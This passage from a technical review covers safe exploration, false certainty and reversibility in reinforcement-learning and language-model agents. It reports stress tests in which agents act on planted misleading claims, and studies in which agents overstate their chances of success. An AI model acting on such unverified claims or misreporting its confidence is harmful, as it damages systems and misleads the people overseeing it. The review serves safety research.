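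Vignola and colleagues use uncertainty differently. They draw $M$ complete versions of the dynamics from a Gaussian process and accept a policy only if it is safe in all of them:

$$J_c(\pi, f^m) \le d - \Delta \quad \text{for every } m = 1, \dots, M.$$

The margin $\Delta$ allows for the difference between the true dynamics and the closest version in the sample. Suppose five versions predict that a policy will have total costs of 6, 7, 7, 8 and 12, and the budget is 10. The average is 8, so an agent that planned with it would accept the policy. The new rule rejects the policy because the fifth version predicts a cost of 12.

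On two simulated problems, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the agent that checked every version of the model stayed safe throughout learning. An agent that checked only the model's average prediction violated the constraint on both. The full method also stayed safe on the race car, using ensembles of neural networks and three random seeds, while an agent that used only the average estimate had higher costs during training. These results are good evidence for planning with several models instead of one.

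The guarantee covers only the Gaussian-process version, and it still requires a known norm bound $B$. It also needs a sample large enough to include at least one version close to the truth. For a state with $n$ dimensions, the required number is

$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\bigl(1 - e^{-n(B^2/2 + \phi)}\bigr)},$$

where $\phi$ grows as the designer demands a closer match. Even with $\phi$ set to zero, four dimensions, $\delta = 0.05$ and $B = 2$ require about 8,900 versions, and $B = 3$ requires almost 200 million. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, but with fewer the theorem no longer applies.

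A wrong confidence interval can also spoil an accurate sample. After each episode, the method moves any version that falls outside the model's confidence intervals to just inside them. If the real stopping distance is 27 centimetres and the interval wrongly says 18 to 22, a version that correctly predicted 27 will now predict 22. Sampling keeps the agent from relying on a single guess when the intervals are right, but it cannot widen intervals that are wrong.

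### Replacing the guessed bound

Fiedler and colleagues propose to take the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. Their algorithm, LoSBO, admits a new setting $x$ only if an earlier measurement $y$ at some setting $x'$ satisfies

$$y - E - L\,|x - x'| \ge h,$$

where $E$ is the largest possible measurement error. This is the Mars rover's test, with the same limit $L$ on how fast safety can change, but $y - E$ replaces the lower end of a confidence interval. The Gaussian process still chooses which admitted setting to try next. If it is overconfident, the agent may explore badly, but it cannot admit anything unsafe.

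If $L$ and $E$ are correct, this guarantee holds with certainty and needs no norm bound. On the same 100 functions, LoSBO had no violations, almost all its runs got started, and its final performance was 90.90%, better than every version of SafeOpt in the comparison. But Fiedler and colleagues obtained $L$ by measuring the steepest slope of the true function on a fine grid and adding 10%, which nobody can do with a real machine. They argue that engineers can judge a limit on the rate of change, because it has a physical meaning, while almost nobody can judge a norm. That is a fair reason to prefer their assumption, but the same kind of assumption stopped Yang and colleagues' agent almost at once when the assumed limit was about 15% too high.

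In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) estimate the norm from the agent's own data. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and sorts them by norm. With their settings, it then discards roughly the top 8% and takes the largest remaining norm, unless a separate neural network outputs a higher one. Their theorem gives 99% confidence that the resulting bound has at least a 90% chance of being high enough.

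In a test with 200 functions, the estimate was too low for two. On one function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe trials when the norm was guessed to be 1, and failed to find the best setting in time when the guess was 25. The new algorithm stayed safe and found the best setting. The new algorithm also tuned the controller of a real pendulum in 30 trials without a violation.

The theorem replaces the guessed bound with the assumption that the norm of the unknown function behaves like a random draw from the same source as the norms of the functions the algorithm generates. Tokmak and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation. In the test with 200 functions, the unknown and generated functions were random sums built in much the same way, so the two failures in 200 occurred under favourable conditions. The assumption may not hold as well for a real machine.

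### Tests that can expose a false bound

Data can sometimes prove that an assumption is false. Say a designer assumes that safety changes by at most 0.4 when a setting changes by one unit, and each measurement is accurate to within 0.1. If the agent measures 1.0 at one setting and 0.2 one unit away, the true values differ by at least 0.6, so the assumed limit is wrong.

The designer can test the assumed norm in a similar way. A computer can calculate the smallest norm of any function that passes exactly through a set of points. The true function passes through the same points, so its norm must be at least as large. If the calculated norm is 12 and the designer assumed 10, the assumption is false. Intervals can also contradict each other. If one model puts the stopping distance at 18 to 22 centimetres and a later one at 25 to 29, either one of them is wrong or the robot has changed. An agent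 that finds any of these contradictions should switch to its fallback policy, because its certificates are no longer valid.

Passing such a test does not show that a bound is true. Wenzel and colleagues point out that finite data generally give only an underestimate of the norm. They try to improve on it by extrapolating from how the calculated norm grows as the measurements become denser. Suppose its square rises from 60 to 90 to 97.5 as the spacing is halved twice. The second increase is a quarter of the first, and if later increases keep shrinking at that rate, the square approaches 100, so the estimated norm is 10. They show that the remaining gap does shrink at such a regular rate for certain kernels and sufficiently smooth functions.

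The method needs exact measurements and safe access to the whole function. It suits an engineer who wants to replace a slow control program with a fast approximation and can run the slow program on any input. An agent exploring a real machine cannot use the method in this form, because its measurements are noisy and it is not allowed to try every input.

The places the agent may not enter are also the most likely to break the bound. Tokmak and colleagues describe a system whose deviation from its resting point is multiplied by a number $a$ at every step. With $a = 0.9999$, a deviation of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 after 100,000 steps. With $a = 1.0001$, it grows to about 22,000. An agent that tunes $a$ from below 1 measures only slow, smooth changes, and a bound that fits all its measurements can still be far too small for a slightly larger $a$.

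## False certainty in language-model agents

An LLM agent usually has no built-in measure of uncertainty like the $\sigma$ of a Gaussian process. Its world model is what its weights and the task text lead it to expect, and it states a confidence only if someone asks. To check whether an agent is wrongly sure of something, researchers can read its written reasoning, ask it to forecast its own success, or plant evidence and watch what it does.

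### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 turn-based puzzle games that tests how well an agent learns unfamiliar rules. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and how to win by pressing buttons or clicking on the grid and seeing what changes. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the designers built each game so that cultural knowledge would help little, and at least two people without special training have solved each one.

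The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need. About 500 members of the public played the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. An agent that completes a level by trying everything therefore scores poorly.

In May 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, studied 160 replays of games played by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18% on the semi-private games, which count for the official scores. The researchers wrote down a winning strategy for each public game. They had two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, compare the models' reasoning with these strategies and look for patterns across games. A person checked the findings.

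Models read the evidence first, and ARC Prize doesn't report how often the human check changed a finding or how often each failure occurred. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in its scored runs, so its traces come from a separate run set up to draw out fuller descriptions. A model's written explanation also may not give the real cause of its move. The replays are better evidence that these failures happen than of how common they are.

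### What went wrong in the replays

The most common failure was learning what a control does but not how to use it to reach the goal. In a game called cd82, Opus 4.7 had learned by step 4 that one button rotates a container, and by step 6 it had observed another button pour or dip paint. It never combined the two into a plan to turn the container the right way and then dip it to reproduce the target picture.

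The models also mistook new games for ones they already knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as a version of *Breakout*, and used its actions to test things that only make sense in *Breakout*. The robot from the single-storey flats made the same mistake when it took the edge of a step for the border of a rug.

Winning a level could even strengthen a false belief. The game ka59 has two characters and two target outlines. Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions on the theory that a click teleports the active character. The theory was wrong, but the level was forgiving enough that the agent won anyway. The second level required it to match shapes and push things, but by then its theory had become "click each target to fill it", and the agent never recovered.

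That first win was very weak evidence. Suppose an agent gives its theory a 50% chance of being right, and an easy level lets it win 95% of the time if the theory is right and 90% of the time if it is wrong. After a win, its confidence should be

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.90} \approx 51\%.$$

An agent is mistaken if it treats the success of its plan as proof that its explanation is correct. People who run software agents can make the same mistake when they check only whether a task finished.

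Opus 4.7 was more prone to false certainty than GPT-5.5, which had nearly the opposite problem. In a game with mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but kept returning to comparisons with *Tetris*, *Frogger*, *Pong* and the Tower of Hanoi instead of acting on it. Telling Opus to doubt its theories might have helped, but the same advice would probably have made GPT-5.5 worse. Both models scored close to zero, so nobody could have worked out which advice to give from the scores alone.

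### How quickly the scores rose

Part of the problem was memory. A *harness* is the software that passes observations to a model and sends its actions back to the environment. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh at each turn.

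Keeping the reasoning, and summarising old history instead of deleting it, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The company has an interest in showing that its model is better than it looked, but the result still weakens the May diagnosis. GPT-5.5 may have kept reopening old questions partly because it couldn't remember having settled them, and Opus 4.7's short notes may have preserved its conclusions without its doubts.

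Then came GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize tested it with its Standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model chooses to write, and with a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. These are some of its scores on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
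| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard figure is the fairer comparison with GPT-5.5's 0.43%, and it is still a very large change in four months. The table also shows how much memory matters. Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort when its reasoning state was preserved than at maximum effort when it wasn't.

With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a frontier model has learned a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected efficiency to continue to distinguish people from machines.

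Unlike the loose stories in the May replays, Astra's notes use a symbolic shorthand that it invented for each game to record object positions, rules and planned moves. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". A note this specific is easy to contradict. If the next frame shows the player somewhere else, something in the model of the game is wrong, whereas almost no frame would contradict a vague idea like "this is a bit like *Breakout*".

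ARC-AGI-3 can reveal false beliefs but can't measure harm, because a wrong move in these games only wastes actions and damages nothing of value. Its scoring discourages some sensible caution. An agent that uses an extra action to confirm its theory scores lower on efficiency, though the same check would be worthwhile before emptying a database. The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals. Astra's results are strong evidence that frontier models can now learn unfamiliar rules quickly, but much weaker evidence that they would notice if a company's tool worked differently from every similar tool they have read about.

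### Agents that forecast their own success

A more direct test is to ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using 100 programming tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose problems typically require changes to several files. One agent wrote a fix, and another estimated the chance of success. The estimator was built on the same model and could read files but not run or change them. It made some estimates before any work started, some after reading the finished fix, and some after searching the fix for bugs as instructed.

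| Model | Tasks solved | Forecast before the work | Forecast after reading the fix | Forecast after searching for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every forecast is far too high. Searching for bugs helped because an ordinary reviewer tends to look for signs that a fix is right. In one task, the fix added a missing field to a list but failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, found that another part of the program would leave the field out of the response, and gave it a 25% chance.

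The forecasts were also poor at distinguishing good fixes from bad ones. AUROC, a standard measure of this, is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing scores 0.5. Forecasts made after reading the fix scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Forecasts made before the work scored slightly higher, between 0.53 and 0.64, although the estimator had less information. With only 100 tasks, that difference could be due to chance.

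False certainty weakens any exploration limit that depends on an agent's stated confidence. Suppose a company applies fixes without human review whenever an agent gives them at least a 70% chance of working. Based on the results of Kaddour and colleagues, 72% of the failing fixes would be applied if the agent made its forecast after an ordinary review, and 45% if it made the forecast after searching for bugs.

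Rescaling the forecasts can correct their calibration without showing which tasks are likely to fail. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a simple statistical correction reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the search for bugs. But an agent that predicts a 35% chance of success on every task, and succeeds on 35% of them, is perfectly calibrated and gives no clue about which tasks to hand to a person. A useful limit also needs forecasts that are lower when the particular fix is bad.

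Asking several models for an opinion did not help much either. Before the work started, all three agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. Like neural networks in an ensemble, they made the same mistake. After the search for bugs, they agreed in only 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident as it worked, whether or not it went on to succeed. Its average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through its work to 17% at three-quarters, and it fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded than on tasks that failed. A rule that stopped the agent when its confidence dropped would have interrupted a lot of good work.

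Programming isn't a special case. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested five models on simulated shopping, household tasks and websites, and on modified copies of the shopping and household tests in which half the requests lacked an important detail. He measured the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|,$$

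which sorts the $N$ runs into bands by stated confidence. In band $b$ there are $n_b$ runs, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share that succeeded and $\text{conf}_b$ is the average stated confidence. An agent that always states 90% and succeeds 30% of the time has an error of 0.6. For GPT-5.1, the error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across the five benchmarks and three ways of asking for confidence. The other four models were overconfident too.

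Matsnev also found that such numbers can be misleading when used as an alarm. On the household tasks, a score that combined GPT-5.1's confidence over all the steps of a run seemed to predict failure, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96, but replacing the confidence values with random numbers gave 0.92 to 0.94. Failed runs last longer, and the combined score falls as a run gets longer, so the score mostly reflected the number of steps.

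### Confidence depends on the tool

Tools can reduce or increase a model's overconfidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in three set-ups: answering from memory, using tools it had not been trained to use, and using tools it had learned to use through reinforcement learning. They recorded its confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three.

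With web search, confidence in wrong answers rose from 88% without the tool to 95% after training on one set of factual questions, and from 86% to 97% on another. With a code interpreter, it fell from about 97% to between 87% and 89% on three sets of mathematics problems. This is probably because a program that crashes or prints the wrong number is direct evidence that the agent is wrong, whereas a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant.

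Each tool was tested on a different kind of question, so the difference could come partly from the subject instead of the tool. And an agent that is 87% sure of its wrong answers is overconfident. The distinction is still useful for agents on computer systems, because their feedback includes both results, such as a failed test, and unverified claims, such as a web page's statement that a command is safe.

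Xuan and colleagues then trained agents to state better confidences. In their preferred scheme, an agent that states confidence $q$ receives

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr) & \text{if its answer is correct,} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

A correct answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one never earns more than 0, so the agent can't do well by giving wrong answers and modestly admitting it. If the true chance of being correct is $p$, the expected reward is highest at

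$$q = \frac{\beta_1\, p}{\beta_1\, p + \beta_2\,(1-p)}.$$

With equal weights this is exactly $p$, so an agent does best by reporting its confidence honestly. If $\beta_1$ is twice $\beta_2$, an agent with a 50% chance does best by claiming 67%, so carelessly chosen weights would train the agent to be somewhat overconfident. The calibration-based training reduced calibration errors by up to 68% compared with the baselines, and much of the improvement carried over to noisier web search. But this training needs questions with known answers, and questions about a command's side effects rarely have them.

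### Evidence that agents overlook

An agent can also stick to a false belief because it doesn't use what is on its own screen. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in three benchmarks. In the command-line and programming tasks, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents run simulated apps, it was a command whose documentation said that it "returns the complete solution to this task". The researchers then counted how often an agent saw the solution and how often it opened or ran it. These are the results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b:

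| Benchmark | Runs in which it saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution | Success without and with the planted solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% | 37.1% | 44.5% → 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98.2% | 17.4% | 45.9% → 46.9% |
| AppWorld | 97.5% | 0.5% | 40.5% → 43.1% |

The agents' reasoning showed little sign that they had ignored the solution deliberately, although a developer might prefer an agent that leaves a file of answers alone, and a cautious agent might suspect a trap. Engländer and colleagues had another model read the agents' reasoning after they had seen the solution and not used it, and checked 50 of its judgements by hand. The agent never suspected a trap in these runs, and it said that it preferred its own approach in at most 5% of them. In SWE-Bench, the reasoning nearly always continued as if the file were not there. Even naming the file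 SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md did not help.

More reasoning increased use of the solution in the command-line tasks, from 11% of runs at low effort to 37% at high effort. A dedicated file-editing tool made agents succeed more often on programming tasks but look around less. The researchers also tried three kinds of extra training, such as removing and restoring files mid-task, but none increased use of the solutions.

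The planted files were helpful, so an agent that ignored them lost only some performance. None contained a warning. If agents ignore warnings as easily, the habit is dangerous, because a comment on the screen saying that a folder holds the only copy of the customer records would not affect the next command. The models here are also well behind the current frontier, and Astra's careful notes suggest that newer ones may do better.

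### Evidence that agents trust too easily

The opposite failure is to act on a claim without checking it. In *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence*, Sheng, Wang and Zhou (2026) built workplace tasks that contain one misleading claim and at least one accessible way to find out that it is wrong. In one task, the agent reads a diagnostic message that the main service has frozen, with a recommendation to switch to recovery mode. The current service state and a health check show that no switch is needed. The user's request is always harmless and doesn't mention the misleading claim.

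The researchers ran 55 such cases on 14 combinations of model and agent software, five times each. In 3,206 of 3,850 runs, or 83.3%, the agent did what the false claim suggested. The average failure rate ranged from 55.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code to 96.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw.

Those rates come from a deliberate stress test, as Sheng and colleagues say, and do not estimate everyday failure. After each round, a generator used feedback from the agents' runs to guide the next case for the same scenario. The uneven results of the best combination, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, are more informative. It never took the false path in a scenario about a database migration. In the run that the researchers examined closely, it read a downloaded helper program before running it, recognised that the program would overwrite its decision, and looked up the current records. But it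 failed every time in two other scenarios, about billing records and a login component, so although it evidently could check its evidence, it did not do so reliably.

Overlooking evidence and overtrusting it are errors in opposite directions, as a little probability makes clear. For a belief $H$ and an observation $e$,

$$\frac{P(H \mid e)}{P(\text{not } H \mid e)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(e \mid H)}{P(e \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

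Suppose an agent is 95% sure that an upload address is current, which is odds of 19 to 1. It then finds a note saying the address is out of date. In this company, such a note turns up for 60% of the addresses that are out of date and, because people write careless notes, for 10% of those still in use. The note is six times as likely if the address is out of date, so the odds that the address is current fall to 19 to 6, a probability of 76%.

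An agent that overlooks the note keeps its estimate at 95%, while one that trusts the note too much acts as if the probability were close to zero and sends the files elsewhere. At 76%, a sensible agent would look up the official list of addresses, which takes one command and changes nothing.

An agent told to take everything it finds seriously may therefore use more planted solutions but also believe more stale notes, which would fix one failure and worsen the other. The two experiments used different models, so they don't show whether one agent can have both faults, but nothing rules it out. A better instruction would tell the agent to notice anything relevant to its next action and then check it against an authoritative source.

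### Exploring before the task begins

One remedy is to let the agent explore before it commits to a plan. *Look Before You Leap* proposes a method called Explore-then-Act. The agent first gets a fixed number of steps in the environment without a task. It then summarizes what it found, including how places connect, what objects do, and which actions failed. Finally, it receives its task along with the summary.

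Training on tasks alone tends to narrow exploration, so the method alternates it with training on exploration. In the exploration rounds, the agent's reward is the share of a predefined list of checkpoints that it discovers, and the algorithm compares several attempts at the same environment. If the agent finds 20%, 30%, 30% and 40% of the checkpoints in four attempts, the average is 30%, so training makes the behaviour in the last attempt more likely and the behaviour in the first less likely. The researchers report that agents trained this way explored more and did better on their later tasks.

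A prompt can achieve a little of this without training. Engländer and colleagues found that an instruction to explore first raised success on the unmodified benchmarks by an average of 2.6 percentage points. On Terminal-Bench, the same instruction raised gpt-oss-120b's use of the planted solutions from 23% to 29% of runs. Adding an instruction to investigate every file it found raised this to 37%, which still left the solutions unused in most runs.

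Both results come from environments where exploring does no harm. On a live system, an agent that tries actions to see what they do takes the risk that an exploration limit is meant to control. Exploring before the task makes sense there if the agent is only allowed to read or works on a copy.

The summary can also pass a mistake on to a later agent. If Opus 4.7 had summarised the first level of ka59, it would probably have recorded that a click teleports the character, and the later agent would have received this as fact. A safer summary would separate what the agent observed from what it inferred. For example, it could include the observation "The character appeared on the target after I clicked", which would still have been true on the second level.

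### Predictions written down in advance

An agent can also state what it expects before each action and compare that with what happens. A mismatch reveals a false belief, so the agent can stop even if it was sure beforehand. Suppose an agent uses the in-house tool that deletes files when someone requests a trial run. If it first writes "this will list 40 files and delete none", it can count the files afterwards, find that 40 are missing, and know that it was wrong about the tool. If it had only checked that the command finished without an error, it might have repeated the command in the next folder.

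The agent's prediction has to be specific enough that the outcome could prove it wrong. "The command will work" fits almost any outcome, just as Opus 4.7's win in ka59 fitted a wrong theory. The prediction also has to cover side effects, since an agent that predicts only the text on the screen will not look for missing files.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a prompt at the right moment helps. When Engländer and colleagues asked the agent to reflect, in a message inserted just after it first saw the planted solution, it used the solution in 53% of runs, up from 37%. They could time the message perfectly because they knew where the solution was. If the agent wrote down its predictions, a result that didn't match could automatically signal it to stop and think, but their experiment didn't test this.

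Extra self-assessment may also distract the agent from its work. Matsnev had agents report separately how confident they were in an action and how incomplete the user's request seemed, and ask for details if the request seemed too vague. This made them better at spotting vague requests. Average task success fell from 28.6% with the simplest confidence prompt to 27.0% with the fuller one, which Matsnev attributes to dividing a limited reasoning budget among too many demands. With roughly 2,500 runs per method, a difference that small could be chance. GPT-5.1's drop on simulated websites, from 32.1% to 19.2%, is less likely to be chance, though it rests on about 100 tasks per method. It seems reasonable to require written predictions before risky commands but not before routine ones such as listing a folder.

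The main weakness of predictions is that the agent learns they were wrong only after it has acted. A tool might delete 40 files before the agent learns that it deletes anything. Predictions limit repeated damage, but they prevent the first accident only if the agent can test its belief somewhere harmless, for example on a folder with two worthless files.

### World models that the agent can run

The most demanding remedy is to write the world model as a program. The program $\hat f$ takes a state and an action and returns the state that should follow. Before relying on it, the agent replays its whole record and checks that

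$$\hat f(s_t, a_t) = s_{t+1} \quad \text{for every recorded step } t.$$

A language model can generate text that explains away an observation that doesn't fit its account, but a program that predicts the wrong state fails when its prediction is compared with the observation. The agent must then revise the program so that it reproduces the new observation and all the earlier ones. This guards against a common kind of patch, which explains the latest observation but contradicts an earlier one.

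Astra did something close to this when ARC Prize evaluated it in PRO-LONG, a more elaborate harness in which the model could write and run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat rules and one for the patrols. Another program, sync_state.py, compared predictions with observations. For longer games, Astra built up small libraries of such code.

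It is hard to tell how much the programs contributed. ARC Prize treats results from PRO-LONG as the joint performance of the model and its tools. Astra also came close to a perfect score with the Provider Adapter harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when OpenAI changed only how the model handled memory. An agent that can remember its reasoning may not need a program to win these games. The stronger argument for programs is about safety, because other people can inspect them. An engineer can read the line specifying that a trial run deletes nothing and ask what evidence supports it, which is much harder when the belief is spread across a model's weights.

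Exact replay suits games in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. In a live computer system, the agent sees only part of the state, and someone else may change a file between two commands. A mismatch might then mean either that the program is wrong or that someone else changed something. The check could allow for some mismatches, but each allowance makes a false belief harder to detect.

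Even a perfect replay covers only what the agent has already tried. Suppose it has run the in-house tool twenty times with ordinary options. One program predicts that an unfamiliar option starts a harmless trial run, and another predicts that the tool ignores the option and deletes the files. Both reproduce all twenty runs exactly. An agent that has written only the first program will be as falsely certain as before, and its clean test record will seem to justify that certainty. An agent that has written both can see that their predictions differ for the command it is about to run, and read the tool's source code before running it.

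## Reversible actions, checkpoints and undo

A falsely certain agent gives no warning before it makes a mistake, but a designer can limit the harm by making its actions reversible. If someone can undo an action, the only loss is the time needed to notice and repair the damage. The designer can then give the agent more freedom, even if it is never uncertain.

Suppose an agent is wrong about an action with probability $p$. A permanent mistake costs $L$, a repaired one costs $r$, and repair succeeds with probability $u$. The expected loss per action is then

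$$p\,\bigl[u\,r + (1-u)\,L\bigr].$$

Suppose losing a database wipes out 10,000 hours of a company's work, restoring it takes 10 hours, and an agent deletes it by mistake once in a thousand actions. Without an undo, the expected loss is 10 hours per action. With an undo that works 99% of the time, it is about 0.11 hours. Most of that comes from the 1% of undos that fail, so in this case making the undo more reliable matters far more than making it faster.

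The extra freedom can also cancel the benefit of undo. If repair works 95% of the time and the company lets its agent make twenty times as many mistakes, it will suffer as many permanent losses as it did without undo.

### What counts as reversible

An action is *reversible* if a known sequence of available actions restores the relevant state within a time limit and before anyone has relied on the change.

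The sequence has to be known because a way back is useless to an agent that can't find it, as in Moldovan and Abbeel's example of a place with two possible layouts. It also has to be available, so a backup that only an absent administrator can open doesn't count. Someone has to decide which parts of the state are relevant, since no undo restores every clock and log entry. The time limit matters because many systems empty their deleted-items folders after a few weeks. The last condition covers cases like a wrong price in an online shop, where the owner can correct the price quickly but some customers have already ordered at the wrong one.

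### Robots that learn the way back

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, had a robot learn two policies at once. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy brings the robot back to its starting conditions. Before the robot carries out an action $a$ that the forward policy proposes in state $s$, the reset policy has to approve it:

$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) > Q_{\min}.$$

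Here $Q_{\text{reset}}$ is the reset policy's expected future reward. If that reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, $Q_{\text{reset}}$ is the estimated probability of getting back. When it is too low, the robot skips the action and the reset policy takes over. As the reset policy improves, the robot can go further from its starting point.

In a small grid world, raising $Q_{\min}$ from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task. In a simulation where a robot arm pushes a puck, the method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training and eventually earned the same reward, though it learned somewhat more slowly. With a simulated runner near a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many resets as ordinary training and ended with a higher reward, partly because the runner spent less time stuck at the bottom.

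The approval depends on an estimate, which can be wrong in places the robot has never visited. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained several estimators and considered a pessimistic rule that stops the robot if any of them gives a value below $Q_{\min}$. This rule doesn't help if all the estimators make the same mistake. The reset reward can also leave out something important. In the running and walking tasks, it was high when the robot stood upright, so a robot that knocked over a lamp and stood up again would count as having reset successfully.

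A year later, Krakovna and others proposed *relative reachability*, which penalises an agent for cutting off states it could otherwise have reached. The blogger miclchen points out in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* that a simpler penalty for irreversible actions reaches its maximum after the first one, so the agent has no further reason to be careful.

Relative reachability avoids this by counting how many states the agent has lost. In its simplest form, the penalty is

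$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\bigl(0,\ R(b,s) - R(x,s)\bigr),$$

where $R(x,s)$ is 1 if the agent can get from its present state $x$ to $s$ and 0 if it can't, and $b$ is a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Suppose a room has two vases, each whole or broken, which makes four possible states. With both vases whole, all four are reachable. After the robot breaks one vase, only two are, so the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks the other as well, only one is left and the penalty rises to 0.75. A penalty for being unable to return to the start would be the same after the second vase as after the first.

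A large enough reward can outweigh this penalty, as it can other penalties. The penalty also requires a model of which states the agent can reach, so an agent that wrongly believes it can mend vases would receive no penalty for breaking them.

### Classes for software tools

For LLM agents, Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes:

| Class | Condition | Suggested policy |
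|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the recorded earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
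| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Never act without explicit authorisation |

One tool can fall into different classes depending on its arguments, and any call the system doesn't recognise counts as R4. An edit to a private file can move into R1 if the company saves the old version first. The system must confirm that the copy exists before the edit runs, and if saving fails, the edit goes back to its original class.

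They drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface to outside services. Of the 203 tools that change something, they rated 115 irreversible and only 31 restorable. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, including all 31 initially rated restorable, and rated only two restorable. He mostly approved suggestions from an AI system, so his review isn't an independent check, but it shows how much a rating depends on assumptions about who might see a change and who has the authority to reverse it.

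The classes also gave agents no more freedom than a simple rule that separates reading from writing. In 1,209 recorded runs of harmless tasks, a gate based on the classes would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule. Saving files before edits would have removed only one request. Few of these agents' actions were eligible, so an agent that mostly edits private files would probably benefit more.

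### Compensating actions

Database programmers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A *transaction* is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. Until the program commits the transaction, it can cancel all of the changes. After that, it has to counteract them with a new action, called a *compensating action*.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, trace the use of compensation in LLM agents to the saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. A saga is a series of steps $T_1, T_2, \dots$, each with its own compensating action $C_1, C_2, \dots$. If step $T_{k+1}$ fails, the program runs

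$$C_k,\ C_{k-1},\ \dots,\ C_1.$$

If an agent has booked a flight and a hotel but can't get a rental car, it can undo the bookings by canceling the hotel and then the flight. It works in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. SagaLLM, a 2025 system, has a language model prepare such compensating actions when it plans the work.

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates compensation for databases. A program between the agent and the database adds two steps to each command. The first copies the rows that the command is about to change, and the second records which rows it affected. The command and both steps run in a single transaction, so the command can't take effect without the record needed to undo it. To reverse the command, the program writes the old values back and deletes any added rows. It blocks any command that it can't make reversible. Requests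 to the database took about 1.3 times as long with these additions.

A compensating action can destroy other people's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table undid the agent's action but also deleted the new row. A check that only compared the database with its original state would have reported a perfect recovery.

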